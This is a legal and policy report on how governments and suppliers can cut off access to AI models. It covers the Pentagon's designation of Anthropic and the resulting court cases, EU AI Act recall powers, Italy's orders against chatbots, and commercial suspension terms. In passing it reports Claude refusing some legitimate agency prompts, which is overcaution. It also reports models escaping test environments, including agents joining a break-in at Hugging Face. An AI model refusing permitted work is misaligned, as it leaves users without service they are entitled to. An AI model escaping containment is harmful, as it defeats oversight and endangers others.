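In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Reliability was part of its objection to surveillance too, since Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But Anthropic also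 argued that AI permits surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law, an objection that a more reliable model would not remove.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic's conditions might therefore have ruled out little that the military wanted to do. But under those conditions, the company would have had a say in what counts as mass surveillance.

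On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency, in a social media post, to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade anyone who does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

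### What the designation does in law

Hegseth's formal determinations of 3 March relied on two statutes. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, after worrying in 2010 that a global supply chain exposed military computers to attack. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national-security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons, and from selling contractors components for them. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the act lets agencies exclude a supplier from their contracts and subcontracts.

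Under either designation, officials stop buying the product and tell contractors to stop using it in work for the department, but the designation does not switch the model off. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department's components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and told them to write the ban into current and future contracts. Contractors need not remove anything until a contracting officer directs them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

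Section 3252 does not cover other agencies or a contractor's unrelated business. A shipbuilder barred from using Claude in a missile system could still use it for payroll. No statute authorized Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity, as the government's lawyers later conceded.

Hegseth did not need approval from outside his department, but Section 3252 required him to consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and tell Congress which measures he had considered. Anthropic received no advance notice of the evidence against it. The letter gave the company 30 days to appeal, and under FASCSA it also had 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, according to Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026).

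Civilian agencies acted on Trump's post alone. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude "effective immediately", and the Department of Homeland Security's leadership ordered firewall blocks on Anthropic's tools. Staff at both agencies had hardly any warning before their own government cut off their access. The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Anthropic's tools, although it had called the risk unacceptable.

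### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations".

The court record describes how a model gets onto the military's systems. Anthropic delivers it to the department or to a main contractor. Cloud companies and the department then test it with prompts that imitate real work, and the department decides whether to deploy it. After that the model does not change. Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what soldiers ask it. Even a correction requires a newly trained model, which goes through the same tests and approval.

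Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. If the Pentagon broke the usage policy, Anthropic would have no direct way to find out and no technical means of enforcing the policy.

Most of this comes from sworn statements by two Anthropic executives. The government had strong reason to contest them but offered no evidence against them. Michael declared on 17 March that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His second declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern", as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted.

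The Pentagon was therefore much safer from a sudden cut-off than the hospital in Nairobi, whose every request depends on servers that others control. Anthropic could still decline to supply the next model, which would leave the military with an increasingly outdated one. Anthropic also controls how each model is trained, which can lead the model to refuse some tasks without anyone at the company intervening.

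The government's main example of such refusals came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude rejected some prompts in 2025. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The example is poor evidence about Claude Gov because the agency was using the commercial model, which had stricter safeguards. It does show that a customer can lose part of a service while the model is still running.

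### The supplier's conditions and the soldier's needs

Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. The most troubling support for his position comes from Michael, who says that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two prohibitions. No commander would want to depend on a supplier answering the phone. But the call would have been a way to relax a prohibition, and it would have been unnecessary if the contract had allowed the use.

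Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software contractor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. He did not identify any attempt to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

At a hearing in July, government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them, Fortune (2026) reported. That argument would apply to every developer's models. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque model, so its only remaining reason for treating Anthropic differently was distrust of the company.

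Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a better argument for the military. Thayer, who writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to the operational uncertainty that arises when a supplier of something essential reserves control over lawful uses. An officer planning an operation needs to know whether the tool will work and whether the contract permits its use.

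Anthropic answered that it knew how its own models failed and could set conditions on what it sold. Amodei wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never tried to limit its technology case by case. The Pentagon could buy elsewhere if it disliked the terms, and he repeatedly offered to help with the move.

That offer addressed much of the military's practical concern. The Pentagon could have kept the deployed copy, agreed on a transition period and bought from a competitor. Both sides accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Anthropic's products, but they disagreed over whether it could also stop its contractors from using them.

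### Two courts, two results

On 9 March Anthropic sued in San Francisco over the § 3252 designation and Trump's and Hegseth's orders, and in Washington over the FASCSA designation. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the San Francisco court issued a preliminary injunction that restored the situation as it stood before 27 February. She did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This left one designation blocked and the other in force, and the final rulings did not change that.

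| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (FASCSA) |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is hostile intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Government's failure to follow procedure | Unlawful | Harmless |
| Reason for the designation | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
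| Result | Permanent injunction | Designation upheld |

Lin held that § 3252 concerns covert sabotage and does not cover a company that openly insists on a contract term. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech without first giving it a hearing. Hegseth had asserted that no milder measure was available but had not discussed any. Michael had provided the risk assessment, although the regulations assigned it to the under secretary for intelligence. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin took this as further evidence that the security rationale was a pretext.

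However, Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for the government on some claims against agencies that had taken no action or only provisional steps. Her ruling still allows the Pentagon to end its contracts with the company by lawful means.

The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one that the secretary had stayed within his powers, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for the majority. FASCSA covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's later petition, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could tamper with a deployed model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply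 Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

Steptoe reports that the judges also relied on Claude's refusals at one agency and on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms. If that is the incident Michael described, the two courts interpreted it very differently, because Lin found only a question and no attempt to interfere. Judge Karen Henderson dissented and would have required malicious intent under FASCSA too.

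The majority's reading has some support in the text, since Congress wrote "any person" in one statute and "adversary" in the other. But the acts listed before "otherwise manipulate" are mostly hostile, and every developer arranges and controls a model by training it. On the majority's reading, almost any AI supplier could qualify. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) similarly concludes that agencies could use the act against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

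On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court. It argued that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

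The latest reports, from late November, show no decision on the petition. Assuming there has been none since, the § 3252 designation remains blocked in December 2026, but the Pentagon can use FASCSA to keep Claude out of its contracts. The Pentagon's own deadline for ending all work with Anthropic passed on 30 September.

### Terms for other suppliers

On 9 January, during the talks with Anthropic, Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The clause covers what the military may do with a model. It would not by itself stop a supplier from leaving when the contract ends, or require the supplier to provide a successor.

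Trump's memorandum of 5 June deals with suspension more directly. It prohibits disabling security agencies' AI systems without government approval, so a developer needs its customer's consent to cut off access. The rule adds little where the military already runs a static copy that the developer cannot reach, but it could matter a great deal for a model that an agency uses over a network. It does not obviously stop a developer from supplying a new version that refuses more tasks, which is the risk the D.C. Circuit accepted as sufficient.

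The government also expects service to continue after a dispute. Hegseth announced that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. Amodei had already offered to help, so the legal basis for the threat was never tested. A transition clause agreed in advance would give the military the same protection and specify how long the supplier had to continue service.

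Congress is considering a Senate bill, mentioned by The Vanguard USA, on incident reporting by large companies that supply AI to the Pentagon. Such reports could help officials spot a failing system, but because they come after an incident, they would not replace advance warning of a suspension.

Contractors who build on these models have less protection than the government does. Trade associations told the California court that the February orders had led to terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude.

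## The importing side: the European Union's power to withdraw a model

In both American disputes, the developer's own government acted. An importing government can also end access by closing its market to a model. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had this power over general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

The power comes from the AI Act of 2024, which binds any provider (roughly, a developer) that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is. Suppose a hospital in Lyon uses the same American model as the hospital in Nairobi. If the Commission has the model withdrawn, the Lyon hospital loses access, but the Nairobi hospital can keep it. The developer could take the EU's 27 countries off its list of supported countries without having to check anyone's nationality.

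The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU law amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed many rules for finished products and changed who supervises them. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the enforcement procedure for models stayed essentially the same.

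Most providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act classes the most capable models as posing "systemic risk", and presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack, according to an overview of enforcement by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

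### From an alert to a recall

| Step | Who decides | Part played by others |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A majority of the scientific panel | The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act |
| Request for information | The Commission | The panel may ask for one |
| Evaluation | The AI Office | It must first consult the AI Board |
| Dialogue | The AI Office, if it wants one | The provider may offer commitments |
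| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall | The Commission | The provider normally gets a hearing |
| Fine | The Commission | The provider must get a hearing |
| Review | The EU courts | The provider may sue |

The AI Office is part of the Commission, and the Act treats the two names as interchangeable. The same institution therefore investigates a model, decides whether to have it withdrawn and fines a provider that refuses.

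The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed for two years, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). At least 31 of them must support an alert. *Article 90*, on the European Commission's website, requires the panel to give reasons for suspecting that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or has the capabilities that bring it under the stricter rules. An alert obliges the AI Office to consider the model but not to act against it.

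The Commission can also open a case without an alert, either on its own initiative or at the request of a national authority. A company that builds products on someone else's model may complain through a channel that opened on 31 July (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). The Lyon hospital would probably have to complain to a national authority instead. The Future of Life Institute thinks the Act may let individuals and organisations complain about models this way, but practice has not confirmed this reading.

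Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition, the Commission can demand the provider's documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance. If the answers are not enough, or if the AI Office suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. Under *Article 92*, in the same edition, it can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and appoint outside experts. It must consult the AI Board, on which every member state has a representative, before an evaluation, but it does not have to follow the Board's advice.

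Before making any of these requests, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. A provider in Anthropic's position in June could have used this legal procedure, with its model still on sale, to make much the same promises that Anthropic made to Lutnick.

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a provider to comply with its obligations, mitigate a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can ask for mitigation only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal does not mention an evaluation and requires only that the request be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, the Commission could request a recall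 on weaker evidence than it needs to request mitigation. The EU's general principle of proportionality should prevent this in most cases, because a court would ask why a milder measure was not enough. In an emergency, however, the Commission might rely on the literal wording.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning finished products, but not for models. Withdrawing a system keeps it from reaching the market, while recalling it takes it away from those who already have it or disables it. If the same meanings apply to models, only a recall would be certain to end the Lyon hospital's access to a hosted model. Even a recall would not disable copies of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 that Europeans already run on their own machines.

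A provider usually gets more warning than Anthropic got in June. Article 94 gives it the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, so the Commission must state its exact grounds and normally allow the provider at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases, the Commission can act first and hear the provider afterwards. The articles on models do not require anyone to warn the provider's customers.

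### What happens if a provider refuses

Article 93 uses the word "request", but few companies would treat it as optional, because the fine for not complying can be large. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. The Future of Life Institute points out that Article 93 does not itself order providers to comply, and derives the duty from their general obligation to cooperate.

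The articles on models do not let the Commission block a model itself. Its powers over finished products go further, and the Omnibus widened them. The AI Office is now the only supervisor of most products whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. ChatGPT is an example, because OpenAI makes both the app and the models. The AI Office can order a company to make such a product comply with the Act and charge it up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. It also has the powers in Article 14 of the 2019 regulation, which allows an authority to have internet companies restrict access to a website as a last resort against a serious risk.

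The Commission could therefore end access to ChatGPT by having the model recalled or by ordering OpenAI to withdraw the app for breaking the rules on AI systems. If OpenAI withdrew only the app, a hospital whose own software calls an OpenAI model through the API would not necessarily lose access to the model.

A provider can challenge a fine before the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Act does not mention a separate appeal against a request to withdraw a model, but the provider could bring an ordinary action for annulment under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, usually within two months. The Commission might argue that a request is not binding and therefore cannot be annulled, though the threat of a fine makes that argument weak. The measure stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. The Lyon hospital would find it harder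 to sue. Someone challenging a decision addressed to another party must generally show that it affects them directly and individually, and the hospital would be one of thousands of customers.

The Act has no set procedure for bringing back a withdrawn model. The provider would presumably have to convince the Commission to drop its request, and could then decide whether to return, since the Commission cannot force it to. The Commission also cannot keep a model running in Europe if the developer's home state orders a cut-off.

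### Why no member state has to sign

*Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin, 2026), describes enforcement as a hybrid system shared between the Commission and the member states. For general-purpose models, however, Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers. According to Recital 162 (reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 162*), this is meant to make the best use of expertise gathered at EU level. Few national regulators could evaluate a frontier model by themselves.

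The single market is another reason. A company that places a model on the EU market can sell it in every member state, so 27 separate regulators could reach 27 different results. The member states gave their consent once, when they adopted the Act with the European Parliament under the treaty article for single-market laws, which requires a qualified majority of governments rather than the unanimity needed for EU sanctions. France cannot veto the recall of a model its hospitals depend on, and it cannot use the Act to ban a model at home if the Commission sees no reason to act.

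France's market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products comply with EU rules, can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model. The request must be necessary and proportionate for the authority's work, and the Act sets no deadline for the Commission to reply. If the authority is investigating a high-risk product and cannot get information about the model inside it, the AI Office must provide any information it considers relevant within 30 days.

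The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives national authorities a stronger position on products that the AI Office supervises alone. According to its recitals, when a national authority submits a well-founded suspicion of an infringement, the AI Office has four months to say whether it will act and, if not, explain why. The AI Office must also notify the national authority before it withdraws a product from that country's market, though the authority can only protest the withdrawal, not stop it.

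A national authority can still act first against a product from a company that did not make the underlying model. Suppose a French firm sells software for screening job applicants and builds it on an American model. If the software breaks the Act's rules, the French authority can order the firm to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the firm does not, the authority can take the software off the French market provisionally and notify the other states. When neither they nor the Commission object within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other states must restrict the software too. If someone does object, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide, and France must lift the measure if it loses. (The periods are shorter for practices that the Act bans outright.)

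This procedure lets one state quickly cut off a product in its own market and gives the other states a say afterwards, while the American model stays available to everyone else. But authorities will have few requirements to enforce against high-risk products at first, because the Omnibus delayed the main ones until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys.

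### Defence and national security

Article 2(3) leaves national security to the member states and excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the French army ran its own copy of a model on military servers, it could probably keep using it after a recall, much as the Pentagon's copy of Claude Gov does not depend on Anthropic's servers. This is uncertain because the exclusion refers to AI systems, while the Commission's power is over models. The developer would have to argue that the army's copy was never on the market, or rely on the general protection for national security.

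An army that uses the same hosted service as the Lyon hospital has much less protection. The army's use would be exempt from the Act, but a developer that closed the service for Europe might not keep it open for one customer, and Article 2(3) does not require it to.

The exclusion also leaves each government free to decide which models its armed forces and intelligence services may use. France could bar an American or Chinese model from its military without asking the Commission, and Germany could allow the same model. If a government cited national security to ban a model for ordinary businesses too, the ban would be easier to challenge under EU law.

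### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission has so far asked providers questions. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission explainer, calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" the AI Office's first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where these are not enough. The AI Office had held such dialogues with providers for a year before August.

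The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date is more likely. In one set of requests, on safety, the Office asked providers how they secure their models, whether independent experts test them, and how they monitor the models after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had stayed out of the informal dialogues.

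Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could wrongly suggest that a reply was optional. Under the Omnibus's rules for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, although it can be liable for a false answer. Article 91, which covers models, has no separate rule for simple requests and requires the provider to supply the information. Article 101 permits a fine for failing to comply, so a provider would take a considerable risk by ignoring the letter.

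On Friday 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon about the questions the following week, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). In the best-known case, more than 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. She said that requests for information were always the first step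 and that investigations were possible.

If a model in one of these incidents broke out of its test environment before release, its developer could argue that the Act did not yet apply, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. That argument gets much weaker once the model is on the market, because the provider must then assess and reduce the model's risks, and an earlier escape is obvious evidence of risk.

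Virkkunen has also suggested that the developers' warnings about their own models might be partly marketing. She did not announce a withdrawal, but she added that if a company says its system is very dangerous, it should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

By early December there was no public report that the Commission had evaluated a model under Article 92, fined a provider or requested a withdrawal under Article 93. A ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images took effect on 2 December. The Commission sent Apple, Google and Meta questions about such apps that day, but it used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

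### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy had already shown that a single member state can end access through data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, allows a national authority to limit or ban a company's use of personal data. A chatbot can hardly run without processing what its users type, so such a ban can in effect end access even though it does not mention the model.

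On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante's president signed the order alone under an urgency rule that required the authority's board to ratify it later. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people about its use of their data, had no adequate legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day, but Italians could still use Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model.

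The order was temporary, and on 11 April the Garante published its conditions for lifting it. By 30 April OpenAI had to explain its data processing, rely on a valid legal basis, let people object to the use of their data and ask users to confirm their age. A full age-verification system could follow later. OpenAI made enough of these changes to restore the service on 28 April, about four weeks after the block. Anthropic, by contrast, had no written list of conditions in June 2026 and no date for meeting them.

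The Garante acted against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, even faster. On 28 January 2025 it asked the two companies behind the chatbot what data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data at once and opened an investigation. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, though some people could reportedly still reach the service through its website. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its main models, and the order did not cover people who ran them on their own machines.

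This order had no end date, and the Garante did not publish a list of required changes like the one it gave OpenAI. Such a list would have been of little use while the companies denied that the Garante had jurisdiction over them. DeepSeek would in practice have had to accept that the GDPR applied before it could negotiate its return.

Italy would find it harder today to repeat its first order against OpenAI. In March 2023 OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so any national data protection authority could act against it directly. Since February 2024 an Irish subsidiary has been responsible for European users' data, which makes Ireland's authority the lead regulator. The Garante can still act alone against OpenAI in urgent cases, but its measures can last no more than three months. Any national authority can act directly against a developer that has no establishment in the EU.

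## Commercial contracts: cloud companies and developers cutting off customers

A developer's or cloud company's contract usually lets it cut off a customer for its own reasons, without a government order. The contract also determines who bears the financial loss when a government orders a cut-off, and under standard terms that is usually the customer.

### What the standard terms allow

Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic can end a contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. It can also do so immediately, without a court ruling, if it "reasonably believes" that the law forbids it to serve the customer.

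Anthropic can suspend a customer on wider grounds, including a security risk, a breach of its rules, a legal prohibition and a material increase in the cost of providing the service. If a new Kenyan rule made it much more expensive to serve Kenya, for example, Anthropic could suspend customers there who had done nothing wrong. It can also suspend customers if one of its own suppliers cuts it off, so a hospital could lose access because of a data centre owner it has no dealings with. Anthropic promises "reasonable efforts" to give written notice and to restore the service once the cause has gone, but it does not promise a minimum notice period.

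The contract incorporates Anthropic's list of supported countries. Changes to the terms normally take effect 30 days after Anthropic posts them, but immediately if it makes them because of a change in law. If Anthropic chose to drop a country, customers there would therefore probably have a month to leave the service, but they might have no time if the reason were new sanctions.

The June 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* requires the company to email customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do. A customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract, and must give 30 days' notice if it does. A government-ordered suspension probably would not count as an "update", and even if it did, the clause would only let the customer end the contract. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a third-party summary, lists three grounds for suspending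 a customer: a legal requirement, a breach of the contract or OpenAI's policies, and the need to prevent harm.

Amazon Web Services, which resells Claude through its Bedrock platform, had similar powers under its 2025 customer agreement. It could suspend an account immediately on notice if the customer's use posed a security risk or might expose Amazon to liability. It could also end the contract at once to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". Because the clause requires only a request, not an order, the White House's approach to OpenAI over GPT-5.6, which no law backed, would probably have qualified.

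Amazon also promised 12 months' notice before it discontinued an important function, unless waiting would break the law, create a security problem or be too burdensome. It could also end the contract if it lost a technology partner whose product it needed. For Claude, Bedrock applies Anthropic's country list and refuses requests from places not on it, so a customer can't avoid the developer's country restrictions by buying through a cloud company.

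These contracts all allow far more notice when a developer is replacing an old model. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5, o3 and several related models from its API on 11 December. Six months is its usual notice for generally available models, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Anthropic's customers, by contrast, lost access to Fable 5 within hours on 12 June.

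Even a planned retirement disrupts customers. OpenAI does not redirect requests to the new model, so software that still names the old one gets an error. Versions that customers have adapted with their own data stop working on the same day. Customers who move from GPT-5 mini to its recommended successor pay quadruple the old price for the text they send and 150 per cent more for the answers. A customer with six months' notice can test a cheaper model, which is difficult to do overnight.

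### Who pays for a government order

Suppose a company spends $10,000 a month on Claude and loses $200,000 of business during a 19-day suspension, about as long as Fable 5 was offline. Anthropic's suspension clause rules out liability for any loss that a suspension causes, so its general liability limit, the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months (here $120,000), hardly matters. The general terms also exclude lost profits and the cost of buying a substitute.

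A company cut off by Anthropic would at least owe nothing for requests it did not send, since Anthropic charges by use. Anthropic's main terms have no refund clause, and separate terms govern prepaid credits. An OpenAI customer may be worse off if it has committed to a minimum spend. ConductAtlas describes such commitments as non-cancellable and fees as non-refundable, except where the law requires otherwise. OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms* also allow it to suspend or cancel a customer's prepaid balance when it suspends the customer's use of the service.

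OpenAI's agreement for sales to the US government provides a proportional refund of unused fees if the company discontinues a service that the customer has contracted for. The corresponding clause of the June 2025 commercial version does not include this refund. The refund could help if OpenAI withdrew a service permanently, but OpenAI might argue that a suspension of a few weeks does not count as discontinuing it.

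*Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026), by the London law firm Bristows, concludes that most suppliers' standard terms leave all of this risk with the customer. It draws on a study of AI contracts by the Cloud Legal Project at Queen Mary University of London. Suppliers often treat a government order as force majeure, an event beyond their control that excuses them from performing, while the customer usually still has to pay. A supplier can reasonably refuse to break the law for a customer, but charging for a service it has stopped providing is harder to justify. Bristows has seen large or strategically important customers negotiate better terms, but a single hospital is unlikely to get them.

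Standard terms also require the customer to comply with export law. Bristows objects that this understates the supplier's role, since the supplier knows its product and could apply for the licence. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from giving access to anyone US law excludes. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5 available only to Americans in June, a firm in Chicago would have had to keep its Canadian staff off the model or break its contract.

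A customer that wants to dispute a suspension must first spend up to 45 days trying to settle with Anthropic, more than twice as long as Fable 5 was offline. Customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain contract with Anthropic's Irish company under Irish law, so a hospital in Lyon would then go to an arbitrator in Dublin. A hospital in Nairobi that bought directly from Anthropic would have to go to San Francisco. Either hospital could ask a court for an injunction without waiting, but a court would rarely order a company to do what its own government forbids.

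The terms let Anthropic suspend service when "applicable law" prohibits it, without specifying whose law. The Lyon hospital could also argue, then, that an American order is not the law that applies to an Irish company. This argument would probably fail in practice, because the Irish company cannot supply a model that its American parent has switched off, and Anthropic's force majeure clause would excuse it anyway.

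### Microsoft and the prosecutor's email

Some of the best-known disputes over cloud companies cutting off customers concern email and storage, which, like a hosted model, run on the supplier's computers. Microsoft was the supplier in three such cases in 2025.

On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order imposing sanctions on the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The order named the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, and barred Americans from providing services to him. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

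Microsoft replied that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection, and that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court. The two versions are compatible, because Khan lost his account while the rest of the court kept theirs. Sources still dispute how much of the decision was Microsoft's and how much was the court's. If the court took part in it, it may have feared that everyone would lose their email if it kept one sanctioned user.

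The distinction mattered little to European critics. An American president had acted against one official, who could then no longer use his work email in the Netherlands. No Dutch authority had approved the loss of access, although the Netherlands hosted the court and was a close American ally.

In June 2025 the United States sanctioned four of the court's judges. Microsoft told *The New York Times* that it had not suspended their accounts and that it had changed its policy to protect customers in such situations. The judges faced the same kind of prohibition as Khan. Either Microsoft had more discretion in February than the wording of the order suggests, or it was willing to take a greater legal risk the second time, unless it had found a legal distinction between Khan and the judges. In October the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office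 software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

### Nayara Energy

The Russian oil company Rosneft owns about 49 per cent of Nayara Energy, which runs a large oil refinery in the Indian state of Gujarat. The EU imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025. Four days later, Microsoft cut off Nayara's access to its email and Teams.

Nayara said it had received no warning and could not reach its data, although it had paid for its licences in full. It accused Microsoft of acting on a unilateral reading of European sanctions and sued in the Delhi High Court. It moved its email to an Indian provider, Rediff. Microsoft had restored the service by the time the court heard the case on 30 July. Microsoft said it was talking to the EU about keeping the service running, and the court closed the case.

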